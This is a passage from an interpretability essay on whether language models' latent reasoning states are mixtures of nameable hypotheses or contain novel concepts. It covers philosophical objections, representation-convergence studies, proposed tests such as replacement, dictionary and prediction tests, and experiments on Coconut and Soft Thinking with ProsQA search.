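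Other concepts take much longer to build from old ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical modern physicist who arrives in 500 AD with electronics and tries to explain how they work. Each definition would depend on others that the audience also lacked. A patient audience could eventually understand, but the explanation would exceed any reasonable length limit.

An argument can also be too long for a person to read even when every part of it can be expressed in human terms. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities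 certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People designed Lean's notation, and any new term in a Lean proof is defined using earlier ones. But reading the proof at one line per second would take 197 days without sleep.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed a later version with 76,000 lines, or about 21 hours of reading. Most of the original length therefore wasn't essential to the argument. Even someone who followed every line of the later version might not see the few general ideas that make the proof work, or be able to tell whether any of them was new.

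### Describing a feature by its weights

One objection is that no feature can be novel, because every feature can be described exactly using the network's parameters. Even if nobody can name a particular direction in GPT-2, the direction's 768 numbers, together with the model's 124 million parameters and the rules for multiplying them, determine when the feature is present on any input. Someone could write all of this out in English and arithmetic.

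A length limit alone does not answer this objection. It rules out a description made of 124 million numbers, but "neuron 1383 fires" is three words long and picks out its concept perfectly. Someone who reads those three words still can't tell which texts make the neuron fire. A description is only usable if it lets people predict the feature without running the model, which is why the definition above requires accuracy as well as brevity. If people may use a computer with a copy of the model, they can predict everything and the objection applies again, so the definition must also specify which tools they may use.

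Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about maps of a network's circuits. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, but this has not been enough to understand the worm.

### Davidson's objection

A more radical objection is that the idea of a wholly alien concept makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language that people couldn't translate at all. The usual explanations for why it would still be a language with concepts, rather than noise, are that it organizes the world or experience, or that it fits them.

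Davidson thinks neither answer works. Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, so anyone who says aliens organize the world differently already assumes that they deal with objects people can pick out too. Fitting all the possible evidence just means being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". But people can't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, an English speaker has to translate the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to say that it is true if and only if snow is white.

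If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that a model's thoughts could be entirely alien, but it still allows for individual alien features. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple predicates with no match in another, and that people can make sense of such gaps when they are local, because the rest of the translation works. The detective's nameless clue is such a gap. Her colleagues share her words for locks, chairs and alibis, so they can at least describe the scenes where she reacts. A language model that answers in fluent English also shares plenty of common ground with people.

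Even with local gaps, there may be no fact about whether a concept is new. Suppose a man watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. His listeners pick whichever reading makes better sense of everything else he believes, and Davidson argues that no general principle or evidence can force the choice.

If OpenAI's sentiment neuron fires on a neutral sentence, it could represent a concept slightly different from sentiment, as Hewitt and colleagues would suggest, or it could represent sentiment with some errors. The number of new concepts researchers find therefore depends on whether they treat such mismatches as new concepts or as errors.

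It is debatable how far this argument applies to vectors, because it is about speakers who hold sentences to be true, and a latent thought need not resemble a sentence. Engineers can also change a latent state and observe the result, which a translator of alien speech can't do.

In an aside, Davidson imagines that Saturnian can be translated into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian but not into English. He asks how anyone would know that a Saturnian speaker was really translating Plutonian. The same question arises when people ask one model to explain another model's vectors.

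### Why there might be many

If novel concepts are possible in this local sense, *Reflections on Neuralese* gives a geometric reason to expect many of them. Token embeddings are very sparse in the latent space, so a single vector can compactly express many things that tokens can't, and a concept that is useful to a model may lie far from any word. GPT-2's token embeddings are indeed sparse. Its 768 coordinates can each be positive or negative, which gives 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations of signs, or about 10²³¹, and its 50,257 tokens can occupy at most 50,257 of them.

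A vector that matches no token's embedding doesn't necessarily have a new meaning. When Soft Thinking blends "divide" with "subtract", the result lies between the two tokens' embeddings, and the two words and their weights specify it completely. The model may also never produce vectors in much of the embedding space.

The argument is harder to dismiss when it counts features instead of points. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to sort a hundred photographs into two labeled piles, but only about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings to describe them. At most one sorting in four million can have its own five-word description. But nearly all of these sortings are arbitrary, and no task would reward a model for learning them. The count shows that many concepts without names are possible, but not which ones, if any, models learn in training.

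Training is the better reason to expect concepts with no human counterpart, since an objective like Coconut's doesn't tie latent thoughts to words. But such an objective only permits unfamiliar concepts and doesn't favor them. They would also have to be useful, or at least no worse than familiar ones.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons why an AI's concepts might have no human counterpart. There may be many workable ways to divide the world into concepts, with the human way reflecting human needs and brains. Some tasks may go better with abstractions that people haven't thought of. The world may also be very different from how people picture it, so that better models of it would diverge from human ones.

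According to the essay, this probably won't happen everywhere. For dogs, tables and other things people can see, the features people use may predict what belongs to the category as well as any others. Alien concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, because people keep replacing their own concepts there.

The essay also discusses concepts invented for one purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which no one would have thought of without the game. Such concepts seem the most plausible source of novelty in latent reasoning. Partway through some kinds of problem, it may be useful to track a quantity that no person has ever had a reason to name.

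### Why there might be few

The opposing view is that the world tends to lead different minds to the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of alignment researcher John Wentworth's work, summarizes his hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when this must happen.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden variable of their own. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

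$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The condition on the left, mediation, means that once Alice knows Λ, she learns nothing more about one chunk from the other. The condition on the right, redundancy, means that she can work out Λ from either chunk alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent Λ is a function of any variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Under mediation, anything the two chunks share must pass through Bob's variable. Alice can work out Λ from either chunk, so Λ is something the chunks share, and Bob's variable must contain it. The result tolerates small errors in the conditions. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each of them determines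 Λ.

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a model. Any human concept that is a natural latent must then be recoverable from the model's variables, which is encouraging for anyone looking for human concepts in a model. But those variables may also hold other things. Ruling out novel concepts would require swapping the roles and showing that the model's own concepts are natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that some observations have no natural latent. The detective's clue, for example, would fail the redundancy condition because it appears in only one room.

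The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A model that predicts better than people violates this assumption, and a new concept would be most useful in those cases. The translation that the theorem guarantees could also be a function far too complicated for anyone to use.

Experimental evidence for convergence comes mostly from comparing models with one another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. In a typical test, researchers take 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they find the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's representation space and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then measure how much the two lists overlap. If the two models' representations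 were unrelated, the overlap would be about 1%. It tends to be higher for more capable language models.

Recent replies narrow the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide models score as similar on some measures even when their representations are unrelated, and that deep models have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of models by shuffling which caption went with which picture. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two representations, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbors. They conclude that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are near each other, but not in how far apart those things are.

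Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the drop in CKA may come from applying the correction to the best match over all layers. They still found the upward trend when they compared models at middle depth or at the last layer, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what makes two representations the same.

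*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers less reassurance that latent reasoning will stay familiar. Untrained language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. In trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the agreement was mostly in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the later computation that turns the input into a decision. Latent thoughts are part of that later computation.

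By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, overwhelming. But novel concepts could exist even if representations strongly agree about which inputs are closest to each other. Two models could share a concept that people lack. A yes-or-no feature that accounts for 1% of the squared distance between typical inputs would seldom change which ten are closest to a given input. And a test based on captioned pictures covers only things that someone has already put into words.

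Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen again once machines outperform people, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. But a machine can also outperform people by being faster or by making fewer mistakes with ordinary concepts. Even so, a system that predicts protein structures or proves new theorems might well need concepts that people lack, so it is a better place to look for them than GPT-2 solving school arithmetic problems, which takes little beyond a teacher's concepts.

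## Which tests could separate the two claims

Wherever researchers look for concepts that people lack, a test is only useful if its result depends on whether such a concept is there. Take a model that is repairing a program and has to decide which line contains the bug. Its latent state could be in any of four conditions:

| | Familiar features only | A novel feature as well |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | The model is nearly certain of line 12, because a variable there has the wrong name. | The model is nearly certain of line 12, because of a pattern in the code that no programmer has ever noticed. |
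| A mixture | The model gives line 12 a weight of 0.6 and line 30 a weight of 0.4, because both contain suspicious names. | The model gives the same weights, but the unnoticed pattern shifted them from 0.5 and 0.5. |

All four combinations are possible, so neither claim implies the other. Evidence of a mixture places the state in the bottom row but leaves the column open, while evidence of a novel feature settles the column but not the row. Even a perfectly accurate list of hypotheses doesn't help with the column, because the list is the same ("line 12: 0.6, line 30: 0.4") in both cells of the bottom row. A test for novelty has to examine what the list leaves out and whether the model uses it.

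### Three words in a plane

Word directions can add up to any vector, so writing a latent state as a sum of them proves very little. In a model with two-dimensional latent states and a three-word vocabulary, the words' directions could be unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every vector in the plane then lies between two neighboring word directions or along one of them, so it is a sum of those directions with weights of zero or more. For example, the unit vector at 60 degrees is the 0-degree vector plus the 120-degree vector. This would be true even if the vector were random noise, or if the model used it for something nobody had ever named.

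The score depends on the vector once the length of the list is limited. If only one word is allowed, the best approximation to the vector at 60 degrees is half of either neighbor, which keeps cos² 60° = 25% of its squared length. The best approximation to a vector at 10 degrees keeps 97%.

A vector can score well by chance. Every vector in this plane is within 60 degrees of a word, so the nearest word captures 71% of a random vector's squared length on average. Close matches are rarer in 768 dimensions, but a large vocabulary offers many more chances of one. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens pointed in random directions, the best 25 would account for roughly a third of a random vector's squared length. Researchers therefore repeat the fit with the same number of random directions and count only how much better the real words score. Real word directions also bunch together, so a stricter control rotates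 the whole set at random, which preserves the angles between words but breaks their connection to the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes a rotated set like this in one analysis.

Random dictionaries can explain a surprisingly large share of the variance in a real model's latent states. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined sparse autoencoders, a popular kind of small network that learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each latent state as a weighted sum of a few of them. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance, using about 160 directions at a time. A dictionary whose directions stayed fixed at random values explained 58%.

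### Replacing the state with its list

A more direct test replaces the latent state with a reconstruction built from a short list of named concepts, then lets the model finish the problem. If those concepts cover everything the model uses, its answers should stay the same. If the state also holds a novel feature that matters, the answers should change, mainly on problems where that feature is present. They should also change more than when researchers delete a random part of the state that is the same size as what the reconstruction leaves out.

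Passing this test can be uninformative. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the latent thoughts from fine-tuned Coconut models, and accuracy on a logic puzzle fell by at most one percentage point, so any list would have passed there. They also replaced individual Soft Thinking blends with their top token, which amounts to a list of length one, and got nearly identical latent states. But the blends in their larger model had an average entropy of only about 0.26 bits, roughly that of two tokens at 95% and 5%, so the replacement discarded little information.

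Failing is also ambiguous. The model's answers may get worse only because the reconstruction is unlike any vector it met in training. The part that the list misses may also be nameable. *Verbalizable Representations* extracted vectors for named concepts by asking Claude to talk about each one, and sixteen word directions typically captured only 6 to 7% of such a vector's variance. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence of novelty, and the important measurement is how the model behaves without it.

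Even then, later layers may recompute the missing concept from other parts of the text, which would hide its importance. The Claude researchers dealt with a similar problem when testing whether the remainder affected the model's output. They held the relevant word coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, so that the concept could not return through those coordinates.

### Lengthening the list

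Repeating the replacement with longer and longer lists gives a curve instead of a single pass or fail. Let $D(k)$ be the divergence between the model's predictions with its original state and with a reconstruction from *k* names, and let $D(0)$ be the divergence when an average state takes its place. The recovered behavior is then

$$R(k) = 1 - \frac{D(k)}{D(0)}$$

If the state is a mixture of two or three nameable hypotheses, *R* should rise to nearly 1 after a few names are added and stay there. If the state also holds a novel feature that affects the answer, *R* should level off lower, perhaps at 0.7, and adding more names should raise it no more than adding random directions would.

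The curve can't stay level forever, though, because a long enough list reproduces the novel feature as well. The informative comparison is between the early part of the curve and the same part for a random dictionary. A slow climb doesn't necessarily mean the feature is novel. A state that encodes odds on twenty yes/no questions could take a very long list to reproduce, even though each entry would be in plain English.

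The choice of names affects the curve as well. For the J-lens, researchers measure how a small change in a latent state shifts the model's later output, and average this over many texts to get one direction per token. A token's score increases with the inner product between its direction and the state (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). But "off-by-one error" is several tokens long, so the basic lens has no direction for it. If the curve leveled off because the state contained this familiar concept, that would look like evidence of a new one. One remedy is to add directions for phrases to the dictionary.

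A word direction need not be a basic unit of the model, either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits the averaged effect into channels, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. If $w_q$ is the row of the output map for token *q*, the J-lens direction for that token is

$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, v_i$$

Every word direction is a blend of channels. If the model used a single channel as a unit, breaking that channel down into words from the list might make it look like a mixture. The same ambiguity arises with green and grue.

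The number of words the J-lens returns is also a poor measure of how many competing guesses the model is making. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of 80 animals, the J-lens returned "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" too. After a few more animals, it returned nearly all 80, including those Claude had not yet read. *Verbalizable Representations* interprets this as one shared category that many word directions represent together.

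The same researchers ran a version of this test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not trained to reason in latent thoughts. They kept adding word directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would, which typically happened after about 25. They measured how much of the vector these directions rebuild, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's behavior they recover.

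### Running each hypothesis separately

Suppose a state supposedly holds line 12 at 0.6 and line 30 at 0.4. Researchers could run the model once with each hypothesis alone and once with the blend, then check whether the blended run matches the weighted sum of the others. If *f* is the model's computation and $e_i$ the input for hypothesis *i*, a model that keeps the hypotheses separate should satisfy

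$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i e_i\Big) \approx \sum_i w_i f(e_i)$$

If the equation holds, the blend behaves like its named parts and nothing else. But a nonlinear model can violate the equation without using any novel concept. For example, a unit in the network might activate for a blend of "butler" and "knife" but for neither word alone. Softmax also distorts blends, as in the murder weapons example, so it is better to compare latent states before softmax.

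Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama-2-7B in *Superposed Decoding*, while developing a way to write several autocomplete suggestions at once. They blended the latest tokens of three drafts, ran the blend through the model, and compared the result with the weighted sum of the three separate results. The cosine similarity averaged at least 0.6 over the first ten steps, which was close enough for short suggestions. But at a similarity of 0.6, the weighted sum accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the blended result. Everything in the blend was an ordinary token with a known weight, so the other 64% is not evidence of a novel concept in the input.

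Soft Thinking relies on the same approximation and applies it at each step, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) describes. Small errors can therefore build up over a long chain of reasoning.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared a model's predictions from three runs: one with a Soft Thinking blend of tokens, one with only the blend's top token, and one with only its second token. They measured how far the blend's prediction was from each of the other two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The blend's prediction was usually very close to the top token's and often near the maximum distance from the second token's. They concluded that the model mostly follows one path.

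The weights on the two tokens matter a great deal, because when the second token has little weight, a perfect average looks much like a model that ignores it. If the two tokens lead to predictions with no words in common, a perfect average at 60% and 40% would lie 0.24 bits from the first prediction and 0.40 bits from the second. At 95% and 5%, it would lie 0.03 and 0.86 bits away. Wu and colleagues therefore also built blends at exactly 60% and 40% and followed them through the layers with the logit lens. This test gives better evidence of collapse, though it still compared the blend with each token alone, not with the weighted sum.

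The test is harder to apply to a learned latent thought, because nobody knows its parts in advance. Researchers would have to read a list of parts from the state, build an input for each part and run the model on those inputs. A mismatch could then come from a missing part, a wrong weight or ordinary nonlinearity. Running a hand-made blend of the same listed parts, with the same weights, would show how much of a mismatch comes from nonlinearity alone.

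### From a list to a paragraph to a new word

Another approach, based on the degrees of novelty, is to make the description of a latent state richer until people can use it to predict what the model will do next. One group makes the prediction from a weighted list of words, another from a paragraph, and a third after learning a new word for some feature of the state from labeled examples.

If the latent state is a mixture of a few hypotheses that people can name, the group given the list should do nearly as well as a group given a longer description. If the list omits which items go together, the group given a paragraph should do better, because a paragraph can include the fact that the butler had the knife. Both groups should do worse than the people who learned the new word only if the state contains a feature with no usable description.

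A paragraph might also help simply because its writer read the problem and guessed what a sensible model would do, without using the latent state. A useful control is a second paragraph from someone who has seen the problem but not the state. If one language model writes the paragraph and another interprets it, the wording might also carry information that no human reader could pick up. Paraphrasing the text before the second model sees it would remove much of that information.

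The last step can fail because of bad teaching. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that remain incomprehensible to people, and excludes unfamiliar ones that people could learn with effort or a good explanation. Successfully teaching a concept shows that it is not alien in this sense, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is, because a better teacher or more examples might have worked.

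Researchers have already tried the paragraph step on language models and the teaching step on a chess program. Doing both with the same latent state would be more informative, because the difference between the groups distinguishes a long description from a new concept.

### Asking for predictions

Kim and colleagues propose having people predict a feature's activity on new inputs, which can test each part of a state separately. People should be able to predict a nameable feature from a phrase, but a novel, learnable one only from examples. The main difficulty is with partly correct descriptions, because the cases they miss might be errors by the model or signs that the feature tracks a different concept, as with the sentiment neuron.

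Language models usually make the predictions because there are so many features. Korznikov and colleagues took 200 features from each dictionary and gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, up to 15 texts that strongly activated each one. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of the feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Half of those texts did. The predictions were right 90% of the time for a standard type of trained dictionary and 88% of the time for a version whose directions had to stay close to random starting points.

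So directions that are mostly random can get neat descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities." The comparison is limited as a criticism, though, because the near-random directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, so training could still determine up to 36% of their squared length. In another version, random patterns determined which texts activated each feature, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Even a high score shows only that a phrase predicts when a direction is active, and the model may not use that direction at all.

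A low score may only mean that the description is poor or that the feature's role isn't visible in the texts that activate it. A high score doesn't guarantee that people would predict equally well from the same description, because a language model made the predictions.

### Planting something known

Before trusting any of these tests on an unknown state, researchers can try them on a state whose contents they chose, such as a deliberate blend when testing the mixture claim. The Claude researchers blended sixteen pairs of country names in forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the weight of each country from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the state changed fairly smoothly with the weight, but from about 38% of the way through the model it tended to jump to one country or the other. A test that finds no mixture in a late layer may therefore be right about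 that layer, even when the input was a blend.

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting on its internal states or making up a plausible story. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore injected the vector for a known concept and checked whether the model noticed and identified it. Models sometimes did. This is a sensible way to check a model's own descriptions, but the injected concepts all had names, so success doesn't show that a model could describe a feature that has no name.

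A control for the novelty claim should use a concept that has no name. The closest example is an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, who chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated vectors by combining about twenty of them at a time. They then trained four types of dictionary, each with as many entries as there were directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones.

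This matters because a novel concept may well be rare. A model could need it for one kind of problem in ten thousand, which is just the sort of feature these dictionaries missed. If a search finds only familiar concepts, researchers should ask whether it would have found an unfamiliar one. (When all the directions were equally common, the most successful type recovered 99.9% of them, so the failure isn't inevitable.)

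A stronger control would be to train a small latent reasoning model on a task that depends on an arbitrary property, such as one of the random sortings of photographs that have no short description. A second, otherwise identical model would learn the same task with a nameable property instead. A good test of novelty should flag only the first model.

### Decodable and used

Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from latent states. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but the model may never use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, paraphrasing the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three conditions for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. It must also be possible to make the state misrepresent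 the property. For example, inserting the pattern for "the bug is in line 30" should make the model more likely to edit line 30 even when the bug is elsewhere.

The first condition is weak by itself. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the patterns that earlier work had taken as signs of parallel search in Coconut. They built a control with the same training curriculum but replaced the latent thoughts with learned filler tokens, so the model fed nothing back to itself. The control showed the same patterns. This casts doubt on any explanation that depends on feeding latent thoughts back, even when a probe can read the candidates clearly.

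To test use, they ran a model on one problem, ran it again on a problem with a different answer, and then repeated the second run with part of the first run's internal state patched in. The indirect effect of that part is

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

where each *D* is the average divergence from the predictions in the first run. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original behavior, and 0 means that it does nothing. This can reveal influence that deletion misses, because a network may have several routes to the same answer and fall back on another when one disappears.

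For novel concepts, it makes sense to test whether a model uses a direction before trying to interpret it. Researchers can't train a probe for a property they can't label, but they can look for directions that strongly affect the answer and then try to name them. Aswal and colleagues isolated the directions to which a model's errors were most sensitive, and found that the influence of latent thoughts was often concentrated in a few of them. Such directions would be good candidates for the description and prediction tests. Most would probably turn out to be familiar, but a direction that changes the answer and fits no description is much better evidence of a new concept than a large remainder.

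### If there are no features to name

So far, we have treated a latent state as a sum of features, with or without names. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a network's entire computation consists of feature directions acting on one another, and people can understand what each direction means in isolation. If so, a big enough catalog of features would completely describe the model.

Researchers have found many directions that represent recognizable things and affect behavior when changed, but this doesn't establish the strong hypothesis that everything in a network takes that form. That hypothesis also combines two separate ideas, because a network could work entirely with directions that people can't interpret, or it could represent familiar things in some other format. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single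 direction represents a day's place in the cycle.

Critics of the strong hypothesis add that a system can represent something without storing it as a separate item, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another because a search through thousands of positions scored it slightly higher, yet no single part of the program may contain the reason. Adding a feature for "this is the better move" would only postpone the explanation, because the program would still need a way to determine when to activate it.

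The number of features found in a state, including novel ones, depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Three colors and three shapes could be six features or nine colored shapes, and a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every example in its training data. Some features might also make sense only in context. A counter that tracks how many times a procedure has run is a familiar idea, but the texts that activate it may have nothing obvious in common, so someone who looked only at those texts could mistake it for a new concept.

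The search for features is still worthwhile, because finding a direction that represents "delete the test" would be useful even if half the network worked differently. But when researchers fail to name something in a state, the state may contain a feature that people have no concept for, or it may not divide into features at all, and researchers may be unable to tell which with current methods. Stability could provide a clue, because if a network has basic units, dictionaries with different sizes and random starting values should contain roughly the same ones. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which they did not, though the dictionaries may be at fault.

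The replacement test avoids much of this difficulty. It measures whether a list of names is enough to reproduce the model's behavior, and it gives a result even if whatever the names leave out has no parts. The difficulty is more serious for the novelty claim, which holds that latent states contain particular features that people lack. If a state doesn't divide into features, there may be no list of human concepts that captures it, but it would also contain no new concept for anyone to learn.

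## What experiments on latent reasoning models have found

Most experiments on latent reasoning models have looked for mixtures, because researchers can pick a puzzle whose hypotheses they know in advance. The usual choice is ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to reward following several paths at once. A short problem might read: "Every lorp is a fen. Every lorp is a tazz. Every fen is a quib. Max is a lorp. Is Max a quib or a droom?" Actual ProsQA problems take three to six steps and have more dead ends. The words "fen" and "tazz" don't show which one leads to the answer, so a solver has to look ahead, follow both, or guess and sometimes backtrack.

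Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after a few latent thoughts, made it continue in words starting with "Every", and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. Early on, the probability was spread over several categories. After more thoughts, it shifted toward the ones that led to the answer. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, a method that visits everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. On this interpretation, each latent thought is a mixture of the categories the search has reached.

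### A search in two layers

Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer could search this way by specifying the weights of one that does. Each category becomes a point with its own token, and each "every" statement becomes a one-way link. The prompt gives a link as three tokens: the point it leaves, the point it enters, and a marker. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the question is whether A leads to E or to G. The search starts with the embedding of A, and the network makes each new thought as follows:

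1. In the first layer, each marker looks back at the two tokens before it and copies them into separate blocks of its own vector. The marker for C→E now holds "from C" in one block and "to E" in another.
2. In the second layer, the current thought compares itself with the "from" block of every marker. The match is positive only if the thought already contains that point. The layer then adds the "to" points of the matching links to the thought.
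3. Attention gives a little weight to everything, so traces of wrong points leak in, and some correct points end up heavier than others. The rest of the second layer sets every weight below a threshold to zero, makes the remaining weights equal, and rescales the vector to length one.

Let $V_c$ be the set of points within *c* links of the start, and $u_v$ the embedding of point *v*. Thought number *c* is then

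$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

In the example, $t_1$ is $(u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$, and $t_2$ contains all five points from A to E, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The network then measures how much of each candidate the last thought contains. The weight is 0.45 for E and zero for G, so the network picks E.

In the proof, the cleanup in the second layer erases any difference in weight between points. Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with latent thoughts and about 75% when it wrote out its steps. A twelve-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%, and guessing would give 50%. In the two-layer model's first step, links from points already reached got an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step,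 these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct route got 2.23. The trained model's thoughts are therefore closer to a weighted set of guesses than the thoughts in the proof are.

### Why training might spread the weight

The training data showed only one correct route per problem, so it isn't obvious why a network would learn to follow the others. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation. Let μ be the strength with which a thought attends to links that leave the points it contains. If μ is zero, the network ignores the links and guesses almost at random. If μ is very large, the points with the most incoming links crowd out the rest. In a simplified network, training changes μ at the rate

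$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\,\bigl(d^* - F(\mu)\bigr)$$

Here α sets the speed of training, *n* is the number of points and *K* is the number reached so far. The correct next point has $d^*$ incoming links from points already reached. *F*(μ) is the average number of such links per point, weighted by the probability the network currently gives each point.

Suppose the search can now reach two new points. D has two incoming links, and E, which is on the correct route, has one. Raising μ makes both points more probable relative to unreachable points, but it helps D more. μ stops growing once the weighted average of the link counts reaches 1, which is E's count, and both points keep some of the probability. If training instead accepted any reachable point as correct, μ would grow without limit.

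In an experiment, the measured counterpart of μ rose and then leveled off after about 125 passes through the training data, as the theory predicts, and the trained model answered 96.2% of test problems correctly. The theory covers only the second layer, replaces softmax attention with a linear version, and assumes that all embeddings are at right angles to each other. A bounded μ may not be the only cause of a mixture. In the earlier study, a network spread its weight in much the same way when it trained on randomly chosen points at the edge of the search, which is close to accepting any of those points.

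### Thoughts made of words

Another approach builds the mixture into the method. Deng and colleagues' "chain of superposition" training starts with written solutions cut into segments of a few tokens each. An encoder reads the solution up to the end of a segment and produces a latent state, which the method turns into a blend of token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. A model learns to reconstruct the rest of the solution from these blends without seeing the earlier written steps. A second stage trains the model to produce the blending weights itself, with random noise added to the targets so that it doesn't memorize them.

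On four sets of school arithmetic problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 55.8%, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning. It used 10.3 reasoning steps, while written reasoning used 56.5 tokens. When Deng and colleagues fed back raw hidden states instead and kept the rest of the method, the average fell to 47.7%. The three methods ranked the same way with a seven-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH-500 benchmark, where blends of words scored 79.8%, written reasoning 73.8% and hidden states 67.8%. Those runs capped reasoning at about 4,000 tokens, which probably lowered the score for written reasoning most.

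Restricting latent thoughts to blends of words improved results on these problems, which suggests that their power doesn't come from content that words can't express. But Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the input layers, which handle other vectors poorly because they learned to process token embeddings. Hidden states might therefore hold useful extra content that the model can't yet use. A blend of words also might not mean what its words mean, since a model could use a particular pattern of small weights as a private code.

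To test whether the thoughts follow several solutions at once, the researchers collected alternative solutions to each arithmetic problem and measured how many of them the weights supported. The average was equivalent to three or four solutions, where 1 would mean a single path. But alternative solutions often share steps. In the example they print, two paths include 20 × 0.5 = 10, so a thought that favors "10" could count as support for both. All the solutions are also correct, so they are different ways to reach the same answer rather than competing answers.

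### Blends that collapse

Pretrained models without such training tend to turn a blend back into a single token. In the top-token replacement test on QwQ-32B, the latent states for the blend and for its top token alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but most of those blends were nearly a single token to begin with. Giving every token in the blend the same weight is a fairer test. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this with the top 3, 10 and 15 tokens, the states were again close to those for the top token alone by the middle layers. With three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 97.1% to 94.0%, and the reasoning grew about a quarter longer. Ordinary Soft Thinking brought no gain in accuracy here, although Zhang and colleagues had reported an average improvement over four benchmarks. It scored 96.8% on MATH-500 and about one point below written reasoning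 on competition problems from AIME 2024.

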